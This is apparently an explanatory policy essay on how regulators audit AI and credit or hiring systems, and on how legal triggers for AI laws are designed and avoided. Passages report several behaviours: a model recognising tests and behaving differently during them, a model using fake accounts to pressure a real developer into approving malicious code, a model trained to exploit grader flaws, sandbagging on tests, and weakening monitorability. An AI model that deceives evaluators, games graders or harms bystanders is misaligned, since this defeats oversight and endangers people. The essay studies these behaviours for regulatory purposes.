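How much a regulator needs to see depends on what the duty requires. Many duties are hard to check from outputs alone, because an output shows what a system did on one occasion but may not show why, or what it would do with another person's file. For example, a manager could read all 40 emails a recruiting agent sent without learning whom it had passed over.

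### Levels of access

Suppose one lender uses a points card and another has a language model recommend whether to lend. A regulator could have four kinds of access to either system.

| Access | What the regulator gets | Points card | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | decisions already made | scores and refusal letters | recommendations and refusal letters |
| Queries | answers to inputs that the regulator chooses | a score of 590 becomes 611 without the late payment | 90 refusals in 100 runs with the late payment, 20 without it |
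| Records | training data, code, logs and test results | the past loans behind the points | the lender's instructions, saved applications, samples of training text |
| Weights | the learned numbers | the points, which anyone can read | billions of numbers, which nobody can read directly |

Auditors use "black-box access" to mean the ability to run queries on a model, and "white-box access" to mean access to its weights and internal calculations. A regulator with the weights can run any query, but still needs records to learn where the training data came from or what the lender's staff knew about a fault.

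Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to both crash-testing it and inspecting every part. They argue that every auditor should at least be able to run queries. Training data and code are weaker evidence of behaviour, because the same data can produce models that differ widely in accuracy and fairness. Queries also expose few trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse them on many models. Past outputs are more limited, since the auditor can't choose the inputs. An auditor under New York City's hiring law can work from an employer's old scores, but needs to run queries to create test data when the employer has too few records.

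### Gillis's simulated lender

American fair-lending law has traditionally examined the inputs to a decision, such as whether the lender considered race. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) argues that this approach fails with machine learning and that regulators should test the outputs instead.

To show why, Gillis built a hypothetical lender from a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston dataset of mortgage applications, adding simulated defaults. Gillis trained a random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, to predict default using data on 2,000 applicants. The data included more than 40 variables for each applicant but left out race. Gillis then applied the algorithm to 2,000 other applicants and compared the predictions by race. The minority applicants had a higher median predicted risk, so a lender that priced loans by risk would have charged them more.

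Gillis tried three ways to fix this through the inputs:

- **Remove the protected trait.** The remaining variables can still reveal it. Gillis could predict whether applicants were above the local median age with a score of 0.84, on the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their marital status with a score of 0.90. A score of 0.84 means that, given one older and one younger applicant, the prediction ranks them correctly 84% of the time.
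- **Remove its proxies as well.** Without the ten variables most closely correlated with race, the gap between the groups' medians narrowed but did not close. Some of the narrowing occurred only because a model with fewer variables gives everyone more similar predictions.
- **Allow only approved variables.** A model limited to a few traditional ones, such as income and debt, predicted default less accurately. This could hurt people whom traditional data describe badly. In 2010 about 11% of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had one too thin or too old to score.

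Leaving race out of a model can even widen a gap between groups. Imagine 900 white and 100 minority applicants. In each group, half have a 5% risk of default and half have a 15% risk, so both groups average 10%. All the low-risk white applicants went to college, but because of discrimination in admissions, only half of the low-risk minority applicants did. No high-risk applicants went. A model that uses only college attendance will predict a risk of 5% for those who attended and about 14.5% for the rest, which averages 9.8% for white applicants and 12.1% for minority applicants. A model that also uses race can predict a lower risk for minority applicants without college than for white ones, and its predictions will average 10% for both groups. However, using race this way might be illegal.

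A regulator therefore cannot predict a disparity from a list of inputs. Gillis wants regulators to run the lender's model on a set of borrowers and check whether similar people get similar prices, and whether a new model creates larger disparities than the old method. Both tests require querying the model and having data on borrowers' race, so the lender's existing outputs are not enough.

### Objections to testing outcomes

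The simulated defaults are a weakness. Gillis derived them from a model of which applications lenders had rejected, then adjusted the rates to match published default statistics. If loan officers had rejected minority applicants unfairly, the simulated defaults would reproduce that bias. The racial gap therefore doesn't estimate the gap at a real lender, and Gillis warns against reading it that way. The results for age and marital status are more reliable because they don't depend on the defaults, but they show only that the data contain information about these traits, not that a model predicting default would use it.

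Others would rather test inputs. Gillis describes a test by Bartlett and colleagues that splits each variable into the part that predicts the outcome and the remainder. If the remainder correlates with race, the lender must drop the variable. An advantage of this test is that the lender learns what to change before anyone pays an unfair price. Gillis replies that even traditional credit variables would probably fail, which might leave the lender unable to set individual prices.

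A more serious difficulty is that a disparity alone does not show that a lender broke a duty. In *Discriminating Credit Algorithms* (2020), Gillis leaves regulators to decide which differences between borrowers justify different prices. That choice can determine whether a lender passes. If borrowers count as similar when they have the same income and debts, many lenders might fail. If they count as similar when the lender's own model assigns them the same risk, any lender that prices strictly by that risk will pass, however bad the model is. Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, a disparity alone would not prove a violation of ECOA either.

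Some tests of outcomes need data that outsiders rarely have. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) audits a real American online lender using records of individual loans and every variable in the lender's model. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2026) argues that enforcement focuses too little on whether predictions are equally valid for each group. Two groups could pay the same average price even if the model ranks the people in one of them almost at random. Repayment records would reveal this, but a lender has them only for people it accepted.

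### The case for looking inside

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against relying on queries alone. Auditors who can only query a model can miss failures they never think to look for. This is mainly a problem for general-purpose models because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an evaluator cannot limit their inputs. Auditors who have the weights can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output. They can also retrain a copy of the model not to refuse requests, and see what it is able to do. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents about how the developer built and tested the model.

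In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that grade models' answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. One unsuccessful team is weak evidence. The other teams relied partly on searching the training data, so the result supports access to that data as well as to the weights.

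Records can also expose a bad design choice that is hard to see in any single output. In Cen and Alur's example, Facebook's news feed around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts. Facebook's data scientists found that posts that attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked the company to justify it, although the formula alone would not have shown how much harm it did.

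Intent is even harder to infer from outputs. A lender that marks applicants down for informal English may be trying to exclude immigrants or may have found that informal English predicts default, and its decisions could be identical in both cases. The CFPB has narrowed ECOA to intentional discrimination, which makes internal emails and design documents more important to a case and outcome statistics less important.

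Checking whether a lender has met its duty to give true reasons for refusing credit also requires more than outputs. A regulator who reads only the refusal letters can check that each one gives a specific reason, but not that the reason is true. A regulator who can query the model can rerun an applicant's file without the stated reason and see whether the decision changes. This works only if the lender has kept the file and the version of the model that made the decision, because a later version's answer is poor evidence of why the earlier one refused the applicant.

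Changing one fact at a time can mislead a regulator. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has either a late payment or high debts, and an applicant has both. Removing only one of them doesn't change the decision, so each seems irrelevant, although together they explain the refusal. The regulator would have to remove both at once. A file with 20 facts has 190 pairs, which a computer can test easily, but larger combinations soon become too numerous to test.

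### When a model recognises a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had become suspicious after measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. AI models can also behave differently in tests, even if nobody planned it, because a test may contain clues that it is a test, such as an implausible company or an overly convenient opportunity to misbehave. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

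This weakens one of Cen and Alur's arguments for queries, that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. They are right about the points card, which adds up the same points for an inspector as for a customer. But suppose an agent misuses a password in 10% of real tasks and in 1% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of an evaluator's tasks, the evaluator will see misuse in only 2.8% of them (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%).

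A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer, who had no part in the test, to approve malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

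A regulator should not treat a model's answers about its own conduct as proof of how it will act. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model seems to have treated the test as a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models detecting the test.

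Observing models in real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but such monitoring appears to be getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that companies typically have one AI model review another's actions and written plans. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how such oversight might change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A log of a model's written reasoning is still useful to an investigator, but a regulator would be unwise to base a duty on it alone.

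### What interpretability can offer a regulator

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as an applicant's sex, from the model's internal numbers. Like Gillis's predictions of age, a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can suppress the internal signal and check whether the recommendation changes.

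Anthropic now uses interpretability to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention. An investigator with these tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the internal evidence links awareness to something the model did. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 did. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results the way they could in the password example.

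Researchers can roughly measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A regulator could require such an experiment before accepting a good test result. It could also use interpretability to choose which transcripts to read closely. These methods are better at finding a problem than at proving that there is none, and they can't yet produce a complete list of a large model's reasons for refusing a loan.

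### The least access for each duty

More access costs more and creates risks, since someone could steal any additional copy of a model's weights. It therefore makes sense to ask for the least access needed to verify each duty.

| Duty | Least access | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | outputs that any customer can collect | whether the notice fails in rare cases |
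| Tell applicants that a tool will assess them | the notice, and records of the employer's software | how managers use the tool |
| Audit scores for bias | past outputs, with applicants' sex and race | whether the scores are accurate |
| Audit written summaries for bias | queries that change only the name | bias that works through other facts |
| Give true reasons for a refusal | queries to the same version, with the saved file | complicated combinations of reasons |
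| Show that a frontier model is acceptably safe | queries and records, plus weights for claims about hidden behaviour | behaviour in situations that nobody tested |

The two notices require different access to check because a missing notice does not always show a violation. Anyone who knows that a chatbot is an AI can see the violation if it never identifies itself as one, but an employer that posts no notice about a hiring tool may not have one.

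Even the simplest check requires deciding who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test, in which the law's presumption is the starting hypothesis. Suppose a law tolerates a missing chatbot notice in up to 1% of conversations, and a regulator samples 300. If the company has to prove that it complies, it needs a sample with no failures, because a chatbot that failed 1% of the time would produce one only about 5% of the time. If the regulator has to prove a violation to the same standard, it needs at least seven failures. With one to six failures, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

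The most demanding duty in the table is to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows why a regulator can't verify one from outputs alone. It argues in part that the company's training processes probably did not produce hidden, pervasive faults, and that internal monitoring would limit the harm from a misbehaving model. A regulator would need training records to assess the first claim and evidence from the monitoring system to assess the second. Tests of the model's behaviour also support the argument, but Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

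Outside evaluators often depend on the developer for even minimal access. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported in September that Anthropic had bypassed the Institute for the first time by releasing the model without giving it to them. If a law requires a safety case but gives the regulator no right to query the model, the regulator can check only whether the document exists and whether its argument is consistent.

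## The same systems tested against each kind of trigger

Legislators usually design a trigger with one type of system in mind, so its weaknesses are easier to see when it meets other types. Take six systems:

- a hand-written scorecard, for which a loan officer chose the points, and which refuses every loan applicant who scores below 600
- a trained scorecard, which works the same way but takes its points from a regression on past loans
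- a summary writer, a small language model that tells a hiring manager things like "she meets the minimum requirement, though her career includes an unexplained gap"
- a misused chatbot, built on one of the latest frontier models, which a manager asks whether to interview someone although its use policy forbids this
- a recruiting agent, built on the same frontier model, which emails 40 people and books ten interviews without scoring anyone
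- a distilled model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a frontier model's text and offered as a chat app for no particular purpose

In the table below, "output form" means New York City's list of scores, classifications and recommendations, without the rest of the city's law. "Technique" means Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, "compute" means the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and "capability" means its test of whether a model matches the most advanced ones. "Use" means the hiring and credit entries in the Act's high-risk list, applied whether or not the system counts as AI. "Influence" means Colorado's law, with the presumption the state adopted in November.

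| System | Output form | Technique | Compute | Capability | Use | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written scorecard | covered | not covered | not covered | not covered | covered | covered |
| Trained scorecard | covered | disputed | not covered | not covered | covered | covered |
| Summary writer | disputed | covered | not covered | not covered | covered | disputed |
| Misused chatbot | covered | covered | covered | covered | disputed | disputed |
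| Recruiting agent | not covered | covered | covered | covered | covered | disputed |
| Distilled model | not covered | covered | not covered | disputed | not covered | not covered |

No trigger covers all six systems. Output form and technique give nearly opposite results because the simplest tools produce the plainest scores. The compute column has no disputed cells, but it is the least relevant to a rejected applicant. The compute trigger covers the misused chatbot only in that its developer must assess the model and protect it from theft. Switching the manager to the distilled model would change the compute result without changing the applicant's position.

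Whether the scorecards are exempt in Colorado depends on the software that adds up the points. The Colorado General Assembly exempted spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning. If a loan officer reads the totals in a spreadsheet before deciding, the hand-written card is exempt. The trained card may be exempt too, because the spreadsheet only adds up points and the machine learning happened earlier. The same regression running on the lender's website would not be exempt.

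The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required a company that builds a covered product on another company's covered technology to obtain the developer's documentation and pass it on. Its example is an application built on another company's language model. But the statute requires documentation only from developers that offered or configured their technology for the decisions it covers, so if the summary writer is built on a general-purpose model, its vendor may have nothing to pass on.

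Only the technique trigger clearly covers the distilled model, and meeting that trigger alone brings hardly any duties under the AI Act. If the model inherited a dangerous skill from its teacher model, a capability trigger would be the best way to catch it, but someone would first have to think of testing the distilled model.

### Five measures

| Trigger | Fit to the harm | Earliest use | Cost of checking | Avoidance | Ageing |
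|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output form | good for cloned voices, poor for hiring | before sale | low | easy, by rewording the output | fast |
| Technique | poor | during development | moderate | easy for simple tools | fast if it lists techniques |
| Compute | rough for catastrophes, very poor for hiring | before training | low | possible, by distillation | fast |
| Capability | good for catastrophes | late in training | high | possible, by weak testing | slow if the level is fixed |
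| Use | good for hiring and credit | before sale, if the purpose is clear | moderate | hard for single-purpose tools | slow |
| Influence | good for hiring and credit | at the decision | very high | easy, by adding a reviewer | slow |

Triggers that apply early tend to be poorly targeted, because what a developer can measure before training is only loosely related to the harm a system might do to someone. The use trigger partly avoids this trade-off. The vendor of a credit scorecard knows its purpose before building it, so a law can require a bias test before a lender uses the scorecard to refuse anyone. A general-purpose chatbot lacks this advantage, because its provider may never learn that a manager used it to screen job applicants.

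How much weight each measure should get also depends on the harm. For a hiring tool, whose mistakes an employer can partly undo, a late trigger that fits well is better than an early one that fits badly. The reverse is true for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

### Ways to avoid a trigger

Yew and colleagues classify avoision under the AI Act by what a company is trying to escape. They include only strategies that would benefit the company. The incentive is plain from the estimates they cite. Compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, so a company has reason to satisfy the text as cheaply as it can. Their taxonomy has three tiers:

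- **Scope.** The company keeps its system outside the law altogether. For example, it could run a model abroad and have a person there turn the output into a decision, so that no AI output enters the EU.
- **Exemptions.** The company describes commercial work as research, or releases a model as open source while withholding what others would need to use it. The precedent they give is Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.
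- **Categories.** The company accepts that the law applies but aims for a lighter class of duties. It could market a teaching tool as a general-purpose model, report only the benchmarks on which its model does badly, or distil a model to below the compute threshold.

One method in the scope tier, called "reverse AI-washing", puts ordinary software on top of AI and would suit the lender with the hand-written card. The lender could have a language model sort 10,000 employers into five bands of reliability and save the list. The loan officer's card would then award 0 to 20 points according to the band of the applicant's employer. A person would have written every rule on the card, but the model's rating of an employer could determine whether that employer's staff get loans. A regulator could reply that the list and the card form a single system, but only if it knew where the list came from.

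The cheapest method is to add a nominal human reviewer. Yew and colleagues present this as a way to avoid the AI Act's definition, on the theory that a system that only advises people is not autonomous. That theory is fairly weak, since the definition allows for varying levels of autonomy. The method is much more promising under laws with an influence test, where the reviewer's independence can determine whether the law applies.

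For an employer with 2,000 applications, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each and approves whatever the tool recommends needs about 17 hours. A reviewer who reads each file for ten minutes needs about 333 hours. If either review exempts the tool from the law, the employer has little reason to pay for the longer one.

Colorado reduced this temptation by requiring that the reviewer have enough time, which an inspector can check against the software's logs. Its statute also contains a stricter definition of "meaningful human review", under which the reviewer must consider the primary evidence, be trained, understand the output's limitations and not default to the output. But that definition applies to the review a person can request after a refusal. A legislature could apply it to the trigger as well, so that a tool would be exempt only if its reviewer met the full definition.

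### What companies have actually done

The evidence for each kind of trigger is uneven. Yew and colleagues call their strategies hypotheses and acknowledge that little avoision under the AI Act had been documented when they wrote in 2025.

| Conduct | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Dropping hiring tools in New York City | a lawyer's second-hand account, without figures |
| Claiming human involvement to escape the city's law | a journalist's account, without figures |
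| Marketing an educational product as general-purpose | suggestive examples of marketing |
| Making a model underperform on tests | an experiment showing that it is possible |
| Distilling a model to stay below a threshold | distillation is common, but the motive is unproven |
| Having a person abroad relay a model's decisions | a hypothesis |

The first two rows draw on Columbia News Service interviews with Michael Schulman, a lawyer who had heard of employers giving up AI tools, and Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms. Schellmann said many employers were treating human involvement as a loophole. This is plausible because many employers told researchers that the law did not apply to them, but nobody has counted how many of those employers had added a human reviewer to avoid it.

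Dropping a tool is not avoision, because an employer that no longer uses software to judge applicants has nothing to audit. The result might still be bad. Some of Schulman's clients had hoped AI would bring them candidates they would otherwise have overlooked, and they worried about returning to alumni networks and word of mouth.

Developers distil models mainly because small ones are cheaper to run, so a regulator who finds a capable distilled model below the threshold can't infer that its developer was avoiding the law. The rule fails to cover the model whatever the developer intended, which is a reason to write rules that don't depend on proving intent.

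Companies can also try to narrow a trigger before it becomes law. Yew and colleagues exclude lobbying from their taxonomy but note that Workday, which sells recruitment software, has proposed rules that would cover AI only if it is a "controlling" factor in a decision. An employer could probably avoid such rules by having a manager give the tool's score slightly less weight than the interview.

### Lists, directives and risk scores in medical software

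American medical software has had its own trigger based on output form. In 2016 Congress removed some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also work from medical information such as symptoms and test results, support or provide recommendations to a professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for them.

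In September 2022 the FDA made its criterion about recommendations depend on the form of the software's output. Fulmer and Paulsen's *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) explained that a list of treatment options, even a prioritised one, would meet the criterion, but a specific course of treatment would not. The FDA's *Your Clinical Decision Support Software* also included risk scores and probabilities of disease among the outputs that made software a device.

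A ranking is a safe form of output in medicine but a regulated one under New York City's hiring law. The difference makes sense because a medical list ranks treatments for one patient and leaves the doctor a choice, while a hiring list ranks people against each other and can replace human judgment, since those at the bottom may never be considered.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, if software found that only one drug suited a patient, the developer could keep it outside the device rules by having it list a second, worse drug. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, largely removes that incentive. A single specific output still fails the criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*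 notes that the FDA also deleted its statement that risk scores fall outside the exemption.

The FDA illustrates the new position with three versions of a tool that predicts heart attacks and similar events.

| What the tool does | Result |
|---|---|
| predicts future risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | no enforcement |
| also uses genetic data with no established relevance | regulated as a device |
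| predicts an event in the next 24 hours | regulated as a device |

All three versions produce a prediction of risk, so they now differ in their inputs and urgency rather than in the form of their output. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the FDA dropped its condition about urgent decisions from the criterion on recommendations but still considers urgency under the criterion on independent review. A doctor with minutes to act has no time to check the software's reasoning and is more likely to follow its output blindly.

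The FDA's line on risk scores lasted a little over three years. That supports the low mark for ageing in the table of measures, although the FDA could change this line faster than a legislature could amend a statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual for the agency to make changes this large without seeking public comment. The FDA could change course again, because the guidance is not binding and a tool that benefits from non-enforcement still fails one of the statutory criteria.

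To test for independent review, the FDA looks at whether the software and its labelling make a review possible, by explaining the method, the data and any missing inputs. It can check this before anyone uses the product. Colorado looks at whether a particular reviewer carried out the review, which is closer to what matters but much harder to establish. The experiment with radiologists showed that people can follow a wrong suggestion even with the evidence in front of them.

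### Combining triggers

The EU uses compute to identify models that may pose systemic risk, then lets developers use test results to argue that theirs do not. The best argument for this design is that it saves money. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 exceed the compute threshold, and a thorough evaluation costs $1 million. Testing only those 20 costs $20 million, compared with $1 billion for all of them. The best argument against it is that the test cannot catch dangerous models that the threshold misses. If five of the 1,000 models are dangerous and two of those are distilled models below the threshold, even a perfect test will find only three. The EU's power to designate smaller models helps if someone alerts the regulator to them.

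**Output form as a presumption.** In Colorado, a score that a manager saw counts as an influence unless the employer proves otherwise. This keeps the advantage of a bright-line rule while letting employers correct its mistakes. But employers must create the evidence to rebut the presumption. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* observes that the draft went well beyond the statute, including on what records employers must keep. A large employer can automate these records, while a small one may find it easier to stop using the tool. The presumption also works poorly for the recruiting agent, because no manager reviews an email that the agent did not send.

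**Duties tied to the decision.** A refusal can trigger a duty to give reasons regardless of what the system produced, as in credit law. Colorado still applies its influence test first, but under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, the form of the output can affect what the company must disclose, not whether it must disclose anything. A company that refuses someone partly because of a score must disclose the score. If it relied on an inference, it must identify the inference and the personal data behind it. The loan applicant would learn that she scored 590, and the job applicant would learn that the software had treated her 14-month gap as a warning sign and which dates it had used.

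This design is the hardest to avoid by changing the output, because the lender or employer still has to refuse people. But it only takes effect after a refusal, so it does nothing for people who were never refused, and an explanation comes too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### Inputs or uses

Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that policy for advanced AI should concentrate on inputs, such as the companies that build models and control over data and computing power. Part of the argument is that the ability to explain things clearly makes a model a good tutor but may also make it useful to a criminal. A regulator responsible for one kind of harm will want to restrict that ability, and liability law does not credit a developer for the benefits of a model that teaches children.

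Leicht also expects agents to make responsibility for outputs harder to assign. If an agent works for many people or has only vague instructions, it may not be clear who is responsible for its actions, and its developer could not have predicted those actions in detail. Other harms come from many products together. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app caused the damage, so assessing each one before release would have missed the problem. Rules about products also don't cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

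Leicht accepts that this approach would allow "some preventable near-future harms", including scams and lost jobs.

Wang and colleagues argue instead for regulating uses and consequences. The same model can raise concerns about bias in hiring, unsuitable content in children's stories and confidentiality in legal drafting. A rule for the model itself must ignore those differences and rely on technical properties such as size and compute, which are poor indicators of any of these concerns. Wang and colleagues call such rules broad in scope but "shallow in substance". They would rather examine every step between a model and a harm and strengthen whichever barrier works best, even one unrelated to AI.

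Leicht's argument is most convincing for models used internally, where there may be no customer or sale to trigger a rule about products. It is less convincing for smartphones, since a rule about phone makers' inputs would not obviously have revealed the effect on teenagers either, and someone would still have had to study the outcomes. It does not help the applicant refused by the hand-written scorecard, because the scorecard needed no training data and almost no computing power.

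Leicht replies to such cases partly by arguing that legislators will pass only a limited number of rules on AI, so passing rules on products leaves fewer for the most severe risks. That is a reason not to make hiring or lending the centre of a new federal law on frontier models, but it is a weak argument for giving up existing protections, such as the right to an explanation for a refused loan, because Congress can keep them without passing anything.
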